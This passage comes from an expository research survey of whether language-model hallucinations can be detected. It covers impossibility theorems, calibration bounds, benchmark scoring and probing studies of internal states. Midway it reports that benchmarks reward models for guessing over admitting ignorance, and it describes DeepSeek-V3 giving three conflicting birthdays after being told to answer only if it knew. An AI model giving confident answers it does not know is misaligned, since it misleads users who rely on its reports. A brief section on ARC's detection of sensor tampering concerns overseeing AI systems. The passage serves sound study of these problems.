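One half of the proof is easy. An algorithm that can identify *K* eventually settles on the right world, and the detector can then look for model outputs that fall outside it.

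The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The identifier first discards every world that lacks some statement the adversary has revealed. This leaves any world that contains all of *K* and more, because no true statement contradicts it. To eliminate those worlds, the identifier runs the detector on each remaining world as though that world were a language model's output. If a world contains statements outside *K*, the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates. The identifier selects the first world on the list that passes both tests, which in the end is *K*.

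Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification. Every world on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares the tell-tale to a fingerprint. The single number *i* is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*. In the second example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits into the range from 1 to *n* for some large *n*. Few lists meet Angluin's condition. Even the list of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fails it.

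### What labelled errors add

In the second version of the game, the adversary must list every statement, true or false, with its correct label. A detector can now win on every list. It checks each statement labelled false and reports hallucination if the model can output it. This works because any falsehood the model can output will eventually appear on the list.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and call labelled errors "fundamentally necessary" for detection. The proof is less useful to an engineer than this suggests, because its detector, unlike a probe, never generalises from labelled errors to new ones. It needs somebody to label the statement in question, much as the librarian in the ChatGPT example would look up each reference. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs in practice and how many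 wrong labels it can tolerate.

Extra information about the true examples can also help. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) add a trace to each true example, a sequence of marks alongside the text that works rather like the comments in computer code. They show that suitable traces make identification possible for every countable list of worlds, using only *k* + 1 kinds of mark for an alphabet of *k* symbols. Since a detector can use any successful identifier, the same traces make hallucination detection possible without labelled errors. In the whole-number game, one mark on each example would be enough if it showed whether the list of truths ever ends. But whoever designs the marks must choose them to suit the real world, so they carry information that the bare examples lack.

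### How far the impossibility result reaches

Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts, mistakes in the training examples and limits on computing power. They argue that this strengthens their negative result, because a detector that fails under such favourable conditions should do no better in practice. The argument seems right for clean data and unlimited computation. They also say the results carry over to examples drawn at random, so the worst-case ordering of the examples matters less than one might expect.

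Other rules make the game harder than the practical problem. The detector must judge the whole model, and a single falsehood among infinitely many outputs makes the verdict "does not hallucinate" wrong. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a milder version, in which the detector only has to determine whether hallucinations exceed some density. The detector must also succeed in every world on the list, while separation only requires doing better than chance on the cases an observer meets.

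Sorting individual statements "in the limit" is trivial by comparison. A detector could call every statement false until the adversary reveals it. Its verdict on any particular statement would eventually be correct and stay correct. But the detector would be useless to a person who needs an answer today, so a result about the limit may imply little about the short run.

More importantly, the proof doesn't use the shared-process argument's premise that one process produces both good and bad outputs. *G* is only a set of possible outputs, so the theorem would still hold if one machine produced all the true statements and another produced all the false ones. The detector fails because it learns only what the model can output and is given no probabilities or internal states.

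### Why some models must produce falsehoods

Other theorems concern how often a model errs. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects these facts, so the training data doesn't show whether an unseen one is true. But a model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 572 < 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts of this kind.

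Here, a model is "calibrated" if, for each probability *z*, the claims it generates with probability *z* appear in natural text with an average frequency of *z*. This has nothing to do with the confidence a model states. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration in this sense.

Their argument relies on an old statistical method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample estimates how often the next fact will be new. If 20% of the lunches in the training data appear only once, about 20% of future reports will be of lunches the model has never met. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for unseen claims. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

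hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *M* the share of facts that appear once. For a perfectly calibrated model with a million examples, *M* = 0.20 and a billion possible falsehoods per fact, the rate is at least 0.193.

The theorem requires an assumption called regularity, which in its simplest form makes all unseen claims equally likely to be true, given the training data. An observer with only that data therefore cannot tell which unseen claims are true, but Kalai and Vempala assume this rather than prove it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration requirement and prove from regularity and the rarity of facts that any model that sometimes produces statements from outside its training data almost certainly hallucinates. If the model spreads its probability over many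 unseen statements, most of those it produces are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has almost certainly picked false ones.

Even so, an observer with the training data could tell most true outputs from false ones in this idealised world, because everything in the data is true and almost everything outside it is false. Rejecting every output missing from the data would catch all the hallucinations and discard very few truths. A theorem guaranteeing errors can therefore hold in a setting where the errors are easy to detect. The rule would work badly on a real chatbot, though, which is useful largely because it can write true sentences that nobody has written before.

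Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They cite experiments in which researchers identified hallucinations using only the model, and consider those findings consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain the five invented references ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane. Published papers usually appear in many places, so few references occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

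### From failed classification to errors

A later paper with OpenAI colleagues connects errors directly to separation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from the set *E* of all plausible errors. The task is to say which are which. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise reject it. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then

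error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them. It tends to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

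Each error the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so a model whose classifier accepts many errors also outputs many errors. If the classifier often rejects valid statements and δ is small, the model must have placed a lot of probability below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so when valid statements are few, most of the probability below the threshold goes to errors. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test items, the model will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time, provided that δ and |*V*|/|*E*| are small.

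A well-calibrated model that fails to separate valid statements from errors will make errors. The converse, that a model that makes errors has failed to separate them, is false. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 valid statements a probability of 0.0008 and each of a million false ones a probability of 0.0000002. One output in five is false, but anyone who can read the probabilities can sort every output correctly. Arguing that nobody can detect hallucinations because models produce them assumes the false converse.

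A model may also fail to separate good outputs from bad solely because of its own limits. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model chooses between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on the words "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on these two prompts, although any reader can spot the mistakes.

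Good performance on Is-It-Valid doesn't guarantee that an observer can catch a model's errors either. The test uses random errors, while a model mostly outputs errors it gives high probability. If the model with the million false statements moved all of its misplaced probability onto one of them, the threshold would still classify the other 999,999 correctly, but it would accept the only false statement the model produced.

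### Models that may answer "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier bound to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". The error rate is still close to the share of training questions that appear once with an answer, if the model is calibrated. They describe errors as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies that such a program is badly calibrated, as measured by δ, though most users would presumably accept that.

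Yet chatbots with plenty of later training still guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Even a user who didn't know that could tell from the three different dates that at least two were wrong, which a single plausible date would not have shown.

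"Why Language Models Hallucinate" puts much of the blame for hallucinations on how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of the ten well-known benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

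Their remedy is to write a confidence target *t* into the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, so a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, for an expected 0.6 points. With a target of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and the same answer has an expected score of −1.

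If this account of incentives is right, a model's confident errors are poor evidence about whether its good outputs can be told from its bad ones. Even a model whose internal states perfectly distinguished its knowledge from its guesses would score best on most tests by guessing when it didn't know. A cautious system that declines to answer when unsure also withholds some correct answers.

### When the difference may be too hard to find

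Some impossibility results come from limits on computation rather than from missing information. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Banerjee and colleagues that reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. But this kind of result rules out only a detector that is right in every case, and a detector that makes occasional mistakes can still be useful, as spam filters are. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also pairs of distributions that differ almost completely but that no efficient procedure can tell apart.

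ARC studies whether anything similar can happen inside a predictive model in its work on sensor tampering, which its founder, Paul Christiano, set out in a 2022 post. A companion post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes learning the normal reason for a prediction from ordinary cases, then checking whether a new prediction has the same reason. This would need no labelled examples of tampering, because the observer could inspect the system's workings as well as its outputs. The detector in Karbasi and colleagues' game cannot inspect the workings of the system it judges.

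Christiano's main candidate for a hard case is the Fermat test, which primes and Carmichael numbers both pass. The Rabin–Miller test separates them by checking intermediate steps. To run a form of the Fermat test on 561, a computer can raise 2 to the power 35 and then square repeatedly until it reaches the power 560, keeping only the remainder after division by 561 at each step. The final remainder is 1, as it would be for a prime. But the remainder is 67 at the power 140 and already 1 at the power 280. If 561 were prime, the last remainder before the first 1 would have to be 560. The 67 therefore shows that 561 is composite, which the final remainder alone does not.

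This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find errors in a network's internal states. But Christiano points out that somebody had to discover which intermediate values to examine and why, and he knows of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests.

Christiano's other example concerns matching, such as assigning every worker in a group to a different suitable job. A computer can fill a table with random numbers wherever a worker suits a job and zeros elsewhere, then calculate the table's determinant. A nonzero determinant proves that a complete assignment exists but doesn't identify one. Christiano uses this to question the intuition that a hidden structure cannot affect a result without appearing somewhere in the calculation. Efficient methods for finding the assignment exist, so the example does not disprove his conjecture.

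Christiano argues that many safety methods fail together if some mechanisms can't be distinguished with a reasonable amount of computation. If a model couldn't learn to recognise tampering, neither rewarding it for honest answers nor better understanding its internals would help. One remaining option is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the intended task is easier. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later algorithm from ARC that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights more efficiently than sampling does. An average over many inputs doesn't identify the cause of any one output, so Christiano's question remains open.

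### The observer each result assumes

| Result | What the observer has | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Karbasi and colleagues, true examples only | True statements, and answers about what the model can output | Supports the conclusion for this observer, if success means an eventually perfect verdict on the whole model |
| Karbasi and colleagues, labelled examples | The same access, plus a correct label for every statement in time | Against the conclusion, but only because someone checks each statement against the world |
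| Kalai and Vempala; Das and Srivastava | Training data that gives no clue to which unseen claims are true | No support, since failure to sort unseen claims is an assumption |
| Kalai and colleagues | The model's own probabilities and a fixed threshold | No support, since the proof runs from failed separation to errors |
| ARC | The system's full workings, but limited computing power | Undecided |

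None of the proofs rules out detecting errors when an engineer can read a model's internal states and has a few thousand answers already marked right or wrong, so whether it works in that case has to be tested by experiment.

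## Reading correctness from a model's internal states

Nearly every study of correctness probes fits a simple classifier to the model's internal states for labelled answers, then tests it on new answers. The details differ between studies and affect what a good score means.

Reading correctness from internal states requires choosing a token and a layer. Early studies read the vector at the end of a statement, because a token's vector contains no information about later tokens. Later studies often read it at the words that state the answer, such as "Columbia" in a long reply about the capital of South Carolina. The best layer varies from model to model, and an engineer who chooses it using the test questions will get an inflated score.

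Some studies test a probe on sentences that people or a script wrote beforehand and the model only reads. Others use answers the model wrote. The argument from a shared process is about a model's outputs, so studies that use the model's own answers test it directly. Results from supplied sentences are relevant only if the same signal also appears in the model's own answers.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compared reading a model's internal states with asking the model directly whether a sentence is true. They compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they filled in sentences from a reference table and made the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row, so that hydrogen got the atomic number 34. They ran the sentences through two models of about seven billion parameters,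 OPT-6.7b and Llama 2, and trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify the sentences from the models' internal states. The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give about 50%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly gave about 54%.

The test on OPT's own writing was much smaller. Three people checked 245 sentences that the model had produced, and the probe classified at most 64% of them correctly. Its AUROC reached 0.76, which suggests that the ranking was better than the cut-off. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, accuracy on the remainder rose to 71%. (Despite the title, neither test involved lying, which requires more than a false statement.)

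### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what an observer can learn from a model's internal states and from its own probabilities. They put about 1,700 questions to three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model marked the answers. If the true answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list of answers for that question.

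For each question they then measured how well a score *S* ranks the candidates:

*K* = share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which *S*(right) > *S*(wrong)

This is the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2, a Google model, strongly favoured BMW:

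| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, so *K* is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 attempts.

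The probe beat every score based on the model's probabilities in all twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of question. Those scores included the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best rival's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2% under a stricter test that also requires the model to give the true answer a probability below 0.01.

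These results show that an observer with access to the internal states can have an advantage over one who sees only the output probabilities. In practice, the advantage was modest. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2%, for the model's default answer, to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, so for about a fifth of the questions a right answer was available but the probe gave a wrong one the highest score.

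The bus example also shows how *K* can overstate how good a probe is. "Volvo" scored 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, so the ranking is right by only 0.015, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. Deciding whether to trust a single answer requires scores that are comparable between questions, and *K* does not measure whether they are.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

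A probe that works on a model's own answers could be reading information from more than one source. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked for the source in 12 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They fitted ordinary probes, then blocked the network from passing information from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", to any later token, and ran the probes again. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

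Sorting cases by whether the probe's verdict flips will always produce two groups, so the labels alone are weak evidence of a real difference between them. Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. Swapping the subject of a question for another, after the model had answered correctly, changed the probe's verdict much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. Deleting the question and giving the model only its answer changed the probe's scores in question-anchored cases but barely changed them in answer-anchored ones.

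Whether an answer is correct usually depends on the question. "Columbia" is correct if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, but not if it asks for the capital of Ohio. If a probe's verdict stays the same when the question is removed, it must rest on something that only tends to go with correctness, unless the answer repeats enough of the question to stand alone, as long answers often do. Luo and colleagues found that cases where the probe relied on the question had higher accuracy and concerned better-known people and things. For obscure subjects, the probe relied more on the answer's own text.

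The distinction also improved detection. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, an ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.89 across question sets. A version that adjusted the flow of information from question to answer, based on which of the two signals seemed to be in use, reached 0.79 to 0.94. Asking the models whether their answers were true gave 0.45 to 0.58, which is close to chance.

Some of the signal about correctness is present before the model starts its answer. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit a probe at every layer and average the scores at the last token of the prompt. Across six models and four benchmarks, this beat the rival methods in 23 of 24 combinations. Three of the benchmarks put a ready-made statement in the prompt, and only TruthfulQA involves errors in answers the models go on to write. Such a score can identify risky questions, but it can't distinguish a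 run that ends in "Canberra" from one that ends in "Sydney", because it is computed before the model samples an answer. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models always choose the most likely token.

### Invented names in long answers

Most of these studies use short answers that each contain one fact, but a chatbot's usual reply contains dozens, some right and some wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that mark invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They asked models for detailed answers about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to check each name or date and labelled it as supported or not.

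The linear probe scores each token from its vector at a late layer, and a name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. Taking the maximum makes sense because the error may be in just one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong.

The table below shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison column gives the best of three uncertainty measures. One of these, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

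| Test material | Linear probe, AUROC | Best uncertainty measure, AUROC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Long medical answers, absent from training | 0.87 | 0.65 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.84 | 86% |
| Mathematics problems, absent from training | 0.86 | 0.79 | 69% |

A variant that also makes small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90 on long factual answers. It still caught only 72% of the invented items at a 10% false-alarm rate, and Obeso and colleagues call it insufficient for high-stakes use. Probes for names can also miss a false connection between two real people or places.

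The labels may be unreliable. The researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and their labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the untouched items. If the labels on the real answers were that unreliable and the labelling mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 when measured against them. The probes scored higher, so either the labels were more accurate on real answers or the probes learned to reproduce some of the labeller's mistakes.

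They also found that a probe attached to one model could detect invented names in text that another model had written, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. This makes it unlikely that the probe depends on some trace of the process of inventing a name. It seems instead to depend on what the reading model knows. The probes did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones, as one would expect if text from larger models contains true facts that the reading model never learned.

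### What a probe may be reading instead of truth

A probe can learn to predict labels from any property that correlates with them in the training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed this problem with negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. On negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Accuracy was below chance in five of the six tests with negations.

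A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes registered it to some extent. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training examples raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some feature that happened to match truth in the training sentences. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". More varied examples can eliminate some of these, but researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes debatable ones such as "France is hexagonal". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also object to the assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe with more than two classes.

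Doing without labels did not solve the problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that takes a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ and looks for a probe *p* that makes this quantity small:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes the lower of them towards zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's version achieved low values on this formula but was only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers they tried, the probe had mostly learned to score sentences without "not" near 1 and sentences with "not" near 0. Those scores satisfy the formula perfectly whether or not the sentences are true.

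Several checks can rule out particular shortcuts. One is a control task, in which researchers assign the labels at random and fit the same probe again. If the probe still does well, it is flexible enough to score well even when the labels are unrelated to the examples. Azaria and Mitchell's probe fitted 86.4% of its training sentences with the real labels but only 62.5% with shuffled ones. On new examples, a probe fitted to random labels should score at chance. A probe that passes this check may still rely on topic or phrasing, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to those features as well as to truth.

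A more direct check is to test the suspected shortcut alone, for example by ranking answers by length. Testing the probe on a new topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, guards against one that has only learned which cities or animals tend to appear in true sentences. Rewording or negating the test sentences guards against one that depends on phrasing. Gekhman and colleagues compared rival answers to the same question, so the familiarity of the question's subject can't explain the ranking, although the familiarity of the answers might. A probe that relies on familiarity is often right, as in the thousand-answer example, but it misses associated hallucinations, which are false answers that come from a strong learned association with the subject.

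### One direction, and how far it carries

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran several of these checks while studying the shape of the signal. They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters and three sets of supplied answers, some factual and some hallucinated. A plain linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.952. With random labels, this fell to 0.500, and ranking answers by length gave between 0.51 and 0.61. Neither a small neural network nor any of a dozen more elaborate designs did better than the linear probe. This is useful because a simple probe has fewer ways to fit accidents in the data.

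The title refers to the difference between two averages. If **μ**₀ is the average internal state for factual answers and **μ**₁ the average for hallucinated ones, the mean shift is

**δ** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀

Scoring each answer by its position along this one direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction from every vector, the AUROC fell to 0.499. They infer that the mean shift is necessary for the signal.

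The fall to chance is less informative than it looks, because a probe of this type would drop to about 0.5 on almost any data once **δ** is removed, whether it had been detecting truth or punctuation. Removing **δ** gives the two groups the same average vector, and the best-fitting logistic regression then gives every entry a weight of zero. The 0.834 is more informative, because a single direction was not guaranteed to do so well.

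The direction did not carry over from one data set to another. The cosine between directions from different data sets averaged about 0.12, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are unrelated. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. In support, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different categories of question and found a cosine of 0.85 between the halves' directions. But the halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so the same pattern would appear if the probes were detecting the habits of each data set's makers.

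The paper's most important result for the shared-process argument comes from a pilot in its limitations section, which tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers to TruthfulQA, but the mean-shift direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself, which is no better than chance. The 0.952 is therefore little evidence of how well anyone could sort this model's outputs. The model's own errors may still be detectable, since the pilot tested the direction from the supplied answers and did not report a probe fitted to the model's own answers.

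Later work has confirmed Levinstein and Herrmann's worry in some settings but not in others. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a 2025 paper that tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements, reports in its subtitle that the representations "rely on superficial resemblance". Obeso and colleagues had more success, with almost no loss on medical answers. In a separate comparison, probes they trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, while probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones. The two papers' results probably differ partly because Obeso and colleagues used broader training material, about 25,000 model-written answers on many subjects.

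### Information and use

Even a probe that generalized perfectly would not show that the model represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can forecast accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not what the uncle believes. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern in a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

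An above-chance score on new examples establishes the first condition for the model and kind of material tested. There is some evidence on the second. When Lee and colleagues pushed one model's internal states along the mean shift, its answers to multiple-choice questions became less truthful, and removing that direction made them more truthful. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not that it does so because it represents falsehood. Gekhman and colleagues' 9% of questions are evidence against the second condition, because the internal states contained enough information to rank the true answer first, but the model never gave it.

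Sorting good outputs from bad requires only information about which are which. Obeso and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Azaria and Mitchell tested probes on models' own answers. All the probes did better than chance on examples they had not trained on, without anyone first checking those examples against the world. For those models and those kinds of question, the full argument from a shared process is therefore false. An engineer who wants to use a probe on different material has to test it there first, because it may not work as well.

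## Experiments that sort errors by their cause

A probe's AUROC averages over all the errors in the test, so it can be fairly high even if the probe rarely detects one kind of error. In the thousand-answer example, the familiarity signal rarely detected errors on familiar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the same pattern in real models. They sorted false answers by how strongly each one depended on the subject of the question, then tested detectors on each group separately. This is probably the most direct test of the argument from a shared process, because the model produces one group of false answers in a similar way to right answers, not just with the same network.

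### One association, two answers

Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago", so a model learns a strong association between the two. Cheang and colleagues imagine a model using it twice. Asked to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", the model writes "Chicago", which they count as true. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it writes "Chicago" again, which is false, because Obama was born in Honolulu. (The first answer is false too. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The example works if "taught" replaces "studied".)

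The false answer about Obama's birthplace is an associated hallucination. The paper contrasts it with the case of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned almost nothing. If the model says that she was born in Portland, the answer is an unassociated hallucination, because the city is plausible but her name had little influence on the choice.

A reader can't tell the two kinds apart, so Cheang and colleagues used an intervention. Earlier research had found that a model recalls a fact in roughly three steps. The early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of its name. The middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt by attention, the mechanism through which one token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The upper layers then pick out the detail that the prompt calls for. Cheang and colleagues ran each prompt normally, then ran it again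 with attention to the name blocked, and compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose only two cities are possible. If blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of Chicago from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of Portland from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.002.

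False answers with a divergence above the average for right answers counted as associated, and the rest counted as unassociated.

The Obama example is only an illustration. The real prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all errors. The numbers for a second model, Mistral-7B, were similar.

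### Detectors and refusals

LLaMA's internal states for associated errors looked much like those for right answers. The silhouette coefficient measures how distinct two clusters are, from −1 to 1. At the last token, it was 0.40 between right answers and unassociated errors, but 0.002 between right answers and associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 new examples of each. The row on sampled answers comes from a separate test with no training.

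| Evidence from LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors, AUROC | Unassociated errors, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every method separated unassociated errors from the same model's right answers fairly well. The best probe separated associated errors from right answers only weakly, and the model's own probabilities did no better than chance.

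Refusal training gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA on 1,000 prompts that had led to one kind of error, each paired with a stock refusal, and 1,000 prompts with their right answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors, along with 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore barely distinguished associated errors from right answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to them.

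Associated errors are more common in answers about well-known people. For the least popular group of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors. If people mostly ask chatbots about famous subjects, the overall figure of 16% understates how often they encounter associated errors. Even for the most popular group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

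### What the labels build in

These results follow partly from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues defined unassociated errors by their weak dependence on the subject's name, so a detector that measures attention to that name would be expected to find them. They acknowledge this, and point out that corrupting the vectors at the name or at the last token also affected right answers and associated errors strongly but unassociated errors only weakly. This supports their distinction, although all three interventions disturb the same flow of information.

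The labels may also account for the 0.69. Every associated error lies above the threshold, but the threshold is the average for right answers, so many right answers must lie below it. Suppose half of the right answers lie below it and the rest have the same distribution of divergences as the associated errors. Sorting answers by dependence on the subject alone would then give an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about truth. A fairer test would compare associated errors only with right answers that also exceed the threshold.

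However, a weak probe result does not show that a model's internal states lack information about truth. Gekhman and colleagues' probes could often rank a true answer above false ones to the same question, and some of their questions also concerned spouses. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their evidence supports this for the detectors they tried, on two small models completing short prompts about four kinds of fact. They did not test long answers, models trained to reason at length, or methods that ask a model how confident it is.

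### Stronger associations in newer models

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction on newer models, using a different measure of association. They first trained small models on 20,000 invented people. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, every kind of detector they tried got worse, including linear probes. Refusal training also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

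For real questions, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

*J* = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

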